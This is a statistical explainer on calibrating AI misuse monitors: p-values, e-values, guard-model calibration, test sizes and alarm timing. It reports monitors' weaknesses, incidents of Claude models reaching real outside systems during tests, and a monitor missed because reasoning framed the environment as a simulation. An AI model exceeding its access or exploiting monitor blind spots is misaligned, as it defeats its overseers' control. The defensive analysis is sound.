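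The replay has to include the grouping step because the monitor searched for its clusters. *Detecting Statistically Significant Communities* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to test a group of nodes against random networks. The first measures how often the same nodes have more links among themselves in a random network. The second measures how often a random network contains any group of the same size that looks better. The first test doesn't account for the search, so in the random network of 200 nodes described earlier, it would give a typical group that the program found a p-value below one in a billion.

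He and colleagues prefer a formula to either kind of sampling, partly because sampled p-values vary between runs and their precision is limited by the number of random networks. The formula gives an upper limit on the p-value for a fixed set of nodes, so it does not account for the search either.

### The price of a very small p-value

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is what a cluster gets if it scores above the whole reference set. To flag k clusters out of m at a false discovery rate of α, Benjamini–Hochberg needs p-values of at most αk/m. The reference set must therefore satisfy

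1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m, or n + 1 ≥ m/(αk)

For one campaign among 10,000 clusters at 10%, the limit is 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 0.00001, so the operator needs about 100,000 harmless reference clusters. If the service produces 10,000 clusters a week, that is ten weeks of traffic known to be harmless.

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that detection fails abruptly when the reference set is too small. With 1,000 reference cases, 1,000 new cases and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, even the smallest possible p-value is low enough only if at least ten cases are flagged together. A perfect detector therefore finds every anomaly in a batch that contains ten, but an average of only 3.1% of them in a batch that contains five, because it can flag those five only when enough harmless cases also happen to score very high.

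A monitor that tests fewer clusters needs fewer reference clusters. If it tested only clusters with at least 20 accounts, and 500 of the 10,000 qualified, 5,000 reference clusters would be enough. The operator has to apply the same filter to the reference traffic, and campaigns with fewer than 20 accounts go untested.

A large reference set makes a small p-value possible but doesn't move campaigns' scores further from those of harmless clusters. If scores follow the bell curves used earlier, a p-value of 0.00001 corresponds to a threshold of 4.26 standard deviations. A monitor whose campaigns score 2 standard deviations above harmless clusters would catch 1.2% of them, and one with a separation of 4 would catch 40%. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that when a fraction π of cases are anomalies and the target false discovery rate is α, the probability of flagging an anomaly must be at least 1 +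 (1/α − 1)/π times the probability of flagging a harmless case. For one campaign in 10,000 clusters and a target of 10%, that ratio is about 90,000. Bayes' theorem requires practically the same ratio for a precision of 90%, whichever correction for multiple tests the monitor uses.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the reference sets an operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an operator with an unlucky set will get p-values that are systematically too small for as long as the set is in use. They offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets. By Hennhöfer and Preisach's approximation, one such adjustment, valid for 90% of sets, raises the smallest possible p-value to about 4.6/n, so the monitor would need about 460,000 reference clusters instead of 100,000.

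Comparing every new cluster with the same reference set makes the p-values dependent, since a reference set with unusually low scores makes all of them too small. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive, in a form that still lets Benjamini–Hochberg limit the average share of false alarms among the clusters it flags. But Fisher's test, which pools all the p-values to test for any outlier, has a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many new cases as reference cases.

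### Using only the highest cluster

A scan statistic uses the same harmless traffic in another way. The operator replays one harmless week at a time, runs the whole pipeline on it, and keeps only the score of the highest cluster. The highest cluster of a new week then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of replays whose highest cluster scores at least as high) / (number of replays + 1)

Nine replays are enough for a 10% limit. At 10,000 clusters a week, they contain 90,000 clusters, and a new cluster is flagged only if it scores above all of them, so the scan saves hardly any data compared with the conformal p-value. But the conformal p-value treats reference clusters as separate draws, which they aren't if one viral prompt produced 30 of them. The scan only requires whole weeks to be comparable, so clusters from the same week can depend on each other in any way. It also limits the family-wise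 error rate, because if a week has any false alarm, its highest-scoring cluster is also flagged.

Recall falls because the most suspicious harmless group in nine weeks sets the threshold. Khilar's detectors, which compared each week with whole past weeks, had the same problem. A 10% limit applies to each week, so it allows about five weeks with false alarms a year. A 1% limit would require 99 harmless weeks, nearly two years of traffic, and the early weeks might no longer resemble the current ones.

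### Clusters that arrive one at a time

All these procedures need a complete batch of p-values. A monitor that blocks requests has to decide on each cluster as it appears, without knowing how many will follow or what their p-values will be.

The simplest solution, alpha-spending, is a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares. The operator gives each future test a share of the 10%, and the shares never add up to more than 10%. If the tests continue indefinitely, the shares must shrink towards zero, so late tests have almost no chance of raising an alarm.

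Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets the monitor earn some of the budget back. Each test costs part of a balance and each alarm adds to it. This makes sense if the aim is to limit the share of false alarms, since with more alarms in total there is room for more false ones. LORD++, a later version, chooses each test's threshold so that

(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none) ≤ α

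The expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the thresholds, so this is an estimate like the one behind Benjamini–Hochberg. Suppose α is 10%, the monitor starts with a balance of 5%, and it spends a fraction 1/(t(t + 1)) of that balance on test number t. The fractions (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The first threshold is 2.5%, and if there are no alarms, the hundredth is 0.0005%. If the first alarm comes on the hundredth test, it adds another 5%, which the monitor spends on the same schedule starting with the next test, so the threshold returns to about 2.5%. Each later alarm adds 10%.

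If the monitor had raised no alarms, the threshold for test number 10,000 would be 0.00000005%, and a conformal p-value that small requires two billion reference clusters. The schedules that statisticians recommend shrink more slowly, but they also approach zero. This decline is called "α-death", and Rebjock and colleagues consider it the biggest practical problem in anomaly detection, where typically fewer than 1% of cases are anomalies. After a year without alarms, the monitor could hardly detect a new campaign. A run of correct alarms, on the other hand, raises the thresholds so much that false alarms get through as well.

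Their remedy is to give old tests and alarms less weight over time, which keeps the threshold above a fixed minimum. The guarantee then covers only the recent past. If the minimum were 0.00001 and the service had 10,000 new clusters a week, a monitor would raise a false alarm about every ten weeks for as long as it ran, even if there were never a campaign.

Robertson and colleagues compared the methods on simulated streams of 1,000 tests, with a 5% target for the false discovery rate. Without correction, the rate reached 65% when 1% of the effects were real. All the corrected methods kept it below 5%, but alpha-spending found fewer than a fifth of the real effects. They also applied the methods to 172,328 p-values from a project that studies what happens when mice lack a particular gene. Testing without correction gave 35,575 findings, Benjamini–Hochberg 12,907, LORD++ 8,517 and alpha-spending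 795. These counts show how strict the methods are but not how accurate, because nobody knows how many of the effects are real.

The proofs for most online methods assume independent tests. According to *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), LOND, an early method, has also been proved to work for positively dependent tests. Robertson and colleagues review simulations with correlated tests in which LORD++ stayed within its limit but SAFFRON, a more powerful relative, sometimes exceeded it. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) states that the theory usually requires each p-value from a harmless case to remain valid given the information used to set its threshold. A monitor that retests a growing cluster with an ordinary p-value breaks this rule because each new test reuses most of the conversations from the previous one.

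### Evidence that allows repeated looks

E-values limit false alarms when a monitor tests the same cluster repeatedly. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null model is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null model. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) notes that the simplest e-value is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of conversations in harmless traffic and 20% of those in a campaign. The monitor's evidence for a campaign starts at 1. Each flagged conversation multiplies it by 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each unflagged conversation multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. In harmless traffic the average factor is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (0.80/0.98) = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1,000.

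Three flags in a row set off the alarm. When unflagged conversations come between flags, about 11 of them cancel one flag. A campaign with the assumed 20% rate sets off the alarm after 26 conversations on average.

In a harmless cluster, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, even if the monitor checks after every conversation forever. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states for any such running evidence M:

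P(M reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets ends with $1 on average. If the gambler stops on reaching $1,000, the chance of getting there is at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average above $1.

The true risk in this example is lower, about 0.05%, because a flag usually raises the evidence well past 1,000 rather than exactly to it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a final date can safely use a lower threshold, but the guarantee no longer holds if monitoring continues past that date.

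The 0.1% limit applies to each cluster separately, so 10,000 harmless clusters could produce up to ten false alarms on average. By Bonferroni's reasoning, raising the threshold for each cluster to 100,000 would keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also describes a counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It flags the k clusters with the largest e-values, using the largest k for which all of those e-values are at least m/(αk), where m is the number of clusters and α is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate. The limit holds under any dependence between clusters. An operator who has only p-values can convert them to e-values, but this loses much of the evidence. With one standard formula, a p-value of 0.00001 becomes an e-value of 158, far below the threshold of 100,000.

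E-values seem to avoid the need for a huge reference set, since a few thousand conversations are enough to estimate a 2% flag rate, but they require a stronger assumption. Each new conversation in a harmless cluster must have at most a 2% chance of being flagged, regardless of the conversations before it. If the true rate in some cluster is 4%, the limit on its false alarm risk rises from 0.1% to about 2.3%. In the network security course described earlier, where the classifier flags 10% of homework conversations, the evidence grows on average and is certain to cross the threshold, typically after about 160 conversations.

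Recall also depends on the assumed rates. If the classifier flags fewer than about 8% of a campaign's conversations, the evidence tends to shrink, and the monitor will usually miss the campaign no matter how long it lasts.

Old harmless traffic can also delay the detection of a new campaign. After 100 conversations with two flags, the evidence has fallen to about 0.0000002, and a campaign that starts at that point takes about 78 conversations to set off the alarm instead of 26. An e-detector solves this by tracking evidence from many possible starting points. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes it as a way to detect a change at an unknown time. Each new start is another chance for error, so the guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms in one cluster are at least 1,000 conversations apart on average, but they will occur over a long enough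 time.

### Results with language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. For example, *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses them to detect watermarks in generated text word by word. So far, tests of monitors have covered single conversations or agent runs, not clusters of accounts.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, tried to predict which runs by AI agents would end in a wrong answer, so a false alarm was a flag on a run that would have succeeded. They estimated likelihood ratios from the scores that a second model gave each step. They set the threshold from the highest estimated ratio that each successful reference run reached at any step, rather than from Ville's inequality, because the inequality assumes exact ratios. This applies the logic of the scan statistic to time.

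The table shows the results on one set of questions at a limit of 40%, far looser than any misuse monitor could use.

| Method | False alarm rate | Failed runs detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratios with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a threshold from reference maxima | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratios with a threshold from reference maxima | 31% | 78% |

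The reference maxima kept false alarms within the limit, and the likelihood ratios recovered most of the recall.

A simpler method may do as well. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated a single threshold on the raw score and compared it with two versions of Sadhuka and colleagues' e-value method, on mathematical problems and harmful conversations. The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit and raised correct alarms earlier, but it detected somewhat fewer errors on the mathematical problems. One version of the e-value method exceeded the false-alarm limit with one model, when the limit was set at 5% and at 10%.

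Detection of harmful text depended more on the underlying score than on the statistical method. It was close to 100% with a classifier trained for the task, but stayed below 80% with a general safety classifier on another set of conversations.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a larger gap between the promised and actual error rates. The monitors used an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether it would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output. Gao set the thresholds on 100 harmless cases, with a margin meant to give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would stay below 10%. The two main monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases were alike, a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time, so the two sets probably differed.

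With a 5% limit, a third monitor in the same experiment caught none of the 38 harmful cases, although its ROC area was 0.92. In another setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Confirming a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 such cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold there and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be badly misleading.

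### When the reference traffic is wrong

All of these thresholds depend on traffic labeled harmless, which may contain campaigns the company hasn't discovered. Such campaigns usually make the monitor miss harm rather than raise more false alarms, because they occupy the top of the reference ranking. Suppose five of the 100,000 reference clusters (0.005%) are real campaigns with very high scores. A new campaign that ranks just below them gets a p-value of about 0.00006, which is six times the limit for a single alarm, so the monitor misses it.

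Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, used six image datasets to measure how many detections are lost when the reference data contains outliers. With a target false positive rate of 1% and outliers making up 5% of the reference data, the actual false positive rate was 0.4%, and the test would have detected about twice as many outliers with clean reference data.

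Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the reference data without looking at them also removed unusual but harmless images, and the false positive rate rose to 3.6%. Bashari and colleagues got better results by labelling the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the true outliers. This raised detection by 79%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%.

An AI company could have analysts review its highest-scoring reference clusters in the same way. But if an analyst mistakes a security course for a campaign and deletes it, the monitor will raise false alarms about later courses. The proof also holds only for up to α(n + 1) labels, which is a single label for a threshold of 0.00001 and 100,000 reference clusters. Bashari and colleagues used more labels than this limit allows in one experiment without exceeding the target rate, but at a much looser threshold of 2%.

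Harmless traffic also changes after calibration, as it did in Khilar's later weeks, and e-values can help detect this. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses them to raise an alarm when a deployed model's predictions stop matching reality. A company could similarly check whether its classifier still flags 2% of conversations from verified customers. If the test compares 2% with a rate of 4%, each flag doubles the e-value and each unflagged conversation multiplies it by 0.98. If the rate does rise to 4%, the e-value would reach 1,000 after roughly 900 conversations. But the change may be among other customers. For example, a prompt that spreads among students would not show up in the traffic of software-testing firms.

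## How can scores be calibrated and error rates measured?

A p-value measures how unusual a cluster would be if it were harmless. Someone who has to act on an alarm usually wants to know the probability that the cluster is harmful. Many monitors output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like this probability, but it can be read that way only if the monitor is calibrated. In a calibrated monitor, for example, about 80% of the cases that score about 0.8 turn out to be harmful.

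To check whether scores are calibrated, a developer groups cases with known true labels by similar score, then compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that are harmful. This invented example has 1,000 cases.

| Average score | Cases | Harmful cases | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 180 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. These points lie below it, so the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.155. Studies of safety classifiers usually calculate ECE from the model's confidence in the label it chose, so a 0.1 probability of harm counts as 90% confidence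 in "harmless".

ECE can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose the monitor in the million-conversation example gives a score of 0.9 to each of its 10,089 alarms and almost 0 to everything else. Only 0.9% of the alarms are correct, so the scores of the flagged conversations are far too high. The ECE is still only 0.009, because flagged conversations are just 1% of the total. An operator should therefore check the calibration of the highest-scoring groups separately.

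### Adjusting the scores

The common corrections start from the log-odds of a score p, which are z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides z by a number T and converts the result back to a probability:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling divides the monitor's logit, z, by a number T before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 3, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82. Platt scaling replaces z/T with az + b, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. In both methods, the developer chooses the values of T, or of a and b, that best fit a set of labelled cases.

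Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability of harm. Suppose two groups of cases are the same size, and 40% of those scoring around 0.6 are harmful but only 30% of those scoring around 0.7. Isotonic regression merges the groups and gives both a probability of 35%. The method can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data. If the top group contains only five cases and all happen to be harmful, they get a probability of 100%.

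None of these methods improves the ranking of cases. Temperature scaling keeps the order exactly, as does Platt scaling if a is positive, and isotonic regression can only add ties. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every conversation a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) showed that good calibration does not ensure low error rates, using about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. All six general-purpose open models were overconfident, and fitting one temperature for each reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62, but the model flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after the correction. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest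 calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

An aggregate monitor is a partial exception, because it may add scores together. Suppose one cluster's three highest scores are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.5, and another's are all 0.7. The sums are 1.99 and 2.10, so the second cluster ranks as more harmful. After temperature scaling with T = 3, the sums are 1.82 and 1.71, and the first cluster ranks higher. The sum of calibrated probabilities is the expected number of harmful conversations. But a monitor can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about a particular topic, and clusters tend to consist of one topic. If a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time overall but only 10% of the time for security homework, 50 homework conversations with that score add up to 40 expected harmful conversations, when the true number is about 5.

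### Correcting for the base rate

Developers often train and calibrate a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Its scores then assume that half of all cases are harmful. If the base rate was π₀ in the calibration data and is π in live traffic, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If a monitor was calibrated on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 on that data. If only 1 in 10,000 live cases is positive, the corrected odds are 99 × 1/9,999, or about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1%.

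| Score with half of cases harmful | Same evidence at 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it leaves a score of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature. Platt scaling can, by adjusting b, but fitting b on live traffic requires labelled harmful cases from that traffic, which are scarce. It is easier to calibrate on a balanced set and then apply the formula. The result is right only if the harmful and harmless cases in that set resemble the live ones.

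The table also shows how precise the original score has to be. If a monitor outputs 99.99% where 99.9% would be right, the corrected probability is 50% instead of 9%. To detect this error, a developer would need thousands of labelled cases with scores that high, because even when 99.9% is the right score, only one case in a thousand is harmless. A language model that answers in whole percentages can't express the difference, because its two highest scores are 99%, which the correction lowers to 1%, and 100%, which it leaves unchanged.

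### How well calibrated are guard models and judges?

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 data sets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average calibration error of any model was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' answers. Errors also varied greatly between data sets. For the first Llama Guard, they ranged from 9.0% to 68.1% on prompts, so a developer could not have predicted its error on one set from its error on another.

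Later tests also found overconfidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard ranked cases well but made many errors with over 90% confidence. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reports that, for models that judged images together with text, confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points in all 14 combinations of model and data. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as a known fault of language models used as judges.

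Hu compared four guard models with the six general-purpose ones, leaving out a benchmark on everyday morality. The guards raised fewer false alarms and had a lower average calibration error, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Hu also compared two ways of getting a confidence score from a general-purpose model. A stated score from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer, but the probability was better at identifying which answers were wrong. An operator who sends uncertain cases to reviewers would therefore do better with the probability. The models were small and are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

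*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul et al., 2026) tested newer models on detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to redirect an AI application. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, missed 93% of the attacks and, on average, gave the missed ones a 98.9% probability of being harmless. Temperature scaling made it less confident, but it still missed the same 39,119 attacks. Jev, a model whose developer trained it to produce calibrated probabilities, had an ECE of 0.54, barely better than Prompt Guard 2's 0.57 after temperature scaling.

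Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures depend heavily on the test data, 88.2% of which were attacks. A detector that gave every input a 1% probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated on traffic where 1% of inputs are attacks, but badly calibrated on this test data.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used as a judge, ranked the inputs best, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.90. Lan and colleagues corrected its scores by fitting a temperature on 1,000 separate examples. On the main test, the correction reduced a measure that penalizes confident errors but raised the expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.27. A correction fitted on one mix of cases may not suit another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction carries over between tasks. Until a developer has checked a monitor's scores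 against labelled cases from its own traffic, it is safer to use them only to rank cases.

### How many harmless cases does a test need?

A monitor with a fixed threshold has a false positive rate whether or not its scores are calibrated. A developer can measure this rate by running the monitor on cases known to be harmless. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this chance is just under 5%. A developer who sees no false alarms in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

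Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000. The monitor in the million-conversation example needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be correct, so showing that it had reached this rate would take about 33,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

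Each false alarm in the test raises the number of cases required.

| False alarms in the test | Cases needed for a limit of 0.1% | Cases needed for a limit of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

A good monitor can easily fail a test of the minimum size, 3,000 cases. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms. A clean result also does little to distinguish between similar rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) covers tests for harmful answers, but the same formula works for false alarms. After 520 clean trials, the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 times their earlier value.

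The calculation assumes that cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 conversations come from 30 customers with 100 each, and errors within a customer have a correlation of 0.1. By the Kish formula, each customer's 100 conversations are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the whole test is equivalent to about 275, so the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. For an aggregate monitor, 3,000 conversations might form only 60 clusters of 50, which at best support a limit of 5% for clusters.

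### Estimating recall

Recall is harder to measure, because the developer has to find harmful cases that the monitor missed. In the million-conversation example, ten harmful conversations are among the 989,911 unflagged ones. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of these at random has a 99% chance of finding none. If the monitor had caught nothing, the chance would still be 90%, so finding none is almost no evidence that the monitor works.

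*SignalCount* (2026) explains that a sample with no harmful cases only sets an upper limit on the rate of missed cases. Here the limit is 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or nearly 3,000 missed cases. With 90 caught, recall could be as low as 3%, though it is actually 90%. Estimating recall directly from the sample is worse. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the usual method for document searches, which is to estimate the number of relevant items from random samples of both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents. Here, a sample with no harmful cases would give an estimated recall of 100%, while a single harmful case would represent 990 missed ones and reduce the estimate to 8%.

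Stratified sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for online platforms that must report how accurately they moderate content. A classifier sorts the unflagged items into groups by how likely they are to break the rules, people check a random sample from each group, and the results are weighted by group size. The estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people decide whether each sampled item breaks the rules.

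Suppose eight of the ten missed conversations are among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the other two are among the 979,911 that scored lower. Checking 1,000 conversations from the first group gives a 57% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 1% for a sample of the same size from all unflagged traffic. But finding no misses in a sample of 1,000 from the lower-scoring group would still be consistent with nearly 3,000 misses there. Stratified sampling can therefore find misses near the threshold but can't rule out many more far below it. Sorting the traffic with a different model from the monitor would help somewhat, although different models often make the same mistakes.

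For an aggregate monitor, reviewers also need to sample whole accounts or clusters, because they could read every conversation from a click farm one at a time and still miss the campaign.

### Planted cases and known incidents

A developer can estimate recall by creating harmful cases and counting how many the monitor catches, rather than searching for harm it missed. If it catches 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 71% to 87%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample large enough to give such a precise estimate would be too expensive. But the estimate applies only to harm like that in the created cases.

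*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published in 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined how AI companies test the monitors that review their own agents' completed work. It found that both OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the actions a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of those flagged pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI objects that this is little reassurance if employees notice only the obvious cases.

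The later stages can matter more than the first. If a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, a filter keeps half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them, the whole system catches 36%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes one company whose offline monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. A recall figure for only the first flag does not account for the step that discards 99.95% of flagged transcripts. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, the delay before detection, and the fraction of all model output that they monitor. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures are informative only if they do.

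GovAI's study is about agents working inside AI companies, but its points also apply to monitors of customers. Planting cases is harder with an aggregate monitor, because the developer has to plant whole campaigns in traffic of realistic volume, or the test will skip the grouping stage. The developer also has to remove the planted conversations afterwards. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores suspicious conversations to compare with later ones, so any left over from a test could cause false alarms about real customers.

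Incidents discovered without the monitor are a more realistic test. If the police or other companies report 20 campaigns and the monitor had already flagged 12 of them, its estimated recall is 60%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The estimate will be too high if the outside reports and the monitor both pick up mainly conspicuous campaigns. GovAI made essentially the same objection to OpenAI's comparison with employees.

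A few known incidents can prove only a little, as an investigation at Anthropic shows. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had left out some transcripts with internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

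The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search with a recall of only 47% would do so 5% of the time. The staff also knew about the four incidents when they designed the larger search. In a separate check, new offline monitors missed one of the incidents because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Synthetic attacks would have revealed this weakness only if someone had thought to include such reasoning.

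Planted cases and known incidents leave out any campaign that nobody has imagined or discovered. If such a campaign scores low, stratified sampling will probably miss it too. Published recall figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Was the alarm raised in time?

A correct alarm can still come at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Aniruddh Pramod and colleagues, measures this with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some show a user spreading a harmful task over several requests, and others show an agent encountering a planted instruction. The harmful transcripts have harmless counterparts for comparison.

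Pramod and colleagues measure detection mainly by recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%. They reject F1 because it changes with the base rate. But their 10% limit is far too loose for a service where harm is rare.

They also define a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's or attacker's goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window runs from message 25 to 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The table shows results for tasks spread over several requests, with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The last two columns can use different thresholds.

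| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a first step extracts | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

A monitor can have an AUC of 0.95 and still have bad timing, because this AUC depends only on the highest score in each transcript. It would be the same whether a harmful transcript got its top score at message 3, at message 30, or at message 71, when the harm is done.

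Almost all the badly timed flags were too early, and some of those are hardly errors. The monitor that looked for overall intent often flagged the user's request immediately before the agent acted on it, one message before the window opened. When the researchers allowed four extra messages, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared. Other early flags came during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may even help a monitor that blocks requests, if the evidence at that point separates harmful users from harmless ones.

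Another part of the benchmark uses transcripts that begin like harmful ones, but in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Most of the models flagged 28–48% of them. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A company that, like Anthropic, also wants to catch attempted misuse would count many of them as correct.

The results have other limits. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and language models labelled where the window opens for tasks spread over several requests. In a check on 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers used the test data to choose the best threshold for timing. With thresholds set on separate data, the share of well-timed flags for Gemma fell by about 12 points on average.

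### Hard harmless cases

Most harmless conversations, such as requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets, are easy to recognise, so a random sample contains few difficult cases. False alarms tend to affect people whose legitimate work looks like misuse, such as security testers and biology teachers.

Suppose 1% of conversations are about security work, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of those and 0.01% of all others. The overall false alarm rate is only 0.06%, but more than 80% of the false alarms fall on security conversations. A random test set of 1,000 conversations would include about ten security conversations and have a better than even chance of showing no false alarms.

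*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes tests from early 2025 in which some commercial detectors flagged any question phrased like an attempt to get around safety rules, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The tests used the BELLS benchmark, which contains harmless, borderline and harmful prompts, but its overall score measures false alarms only on harmless prompts in plain wording. The developers left the others out of this measure because they considered them ambiguous. That makes the score cleaner, but a detector can do well on it and still flag harmless requests because of their phrasing.

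Hard cases are also an efficient way to compare monitors. Kaur calculates that one trial in which an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time is as informative as about 4,400 trials with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Similarly, if a poor monitor nearly always flags a lesson on how viruses spread and a good one rarely does, that lesson is as informative as thousands of random conversations.

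A test set with many hard cases will overstate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. If half the test conversations in the security example were about security work, the monitor would wrongly flag 2.5% of the set, about 40 times its real rate. The developer should measure each group separately and weight the results by each group's share of live traffic. Publishing the separate rates would also let security testers see that their risk of a wrongful flag is 5%, compared with 0.06% across all traffic.

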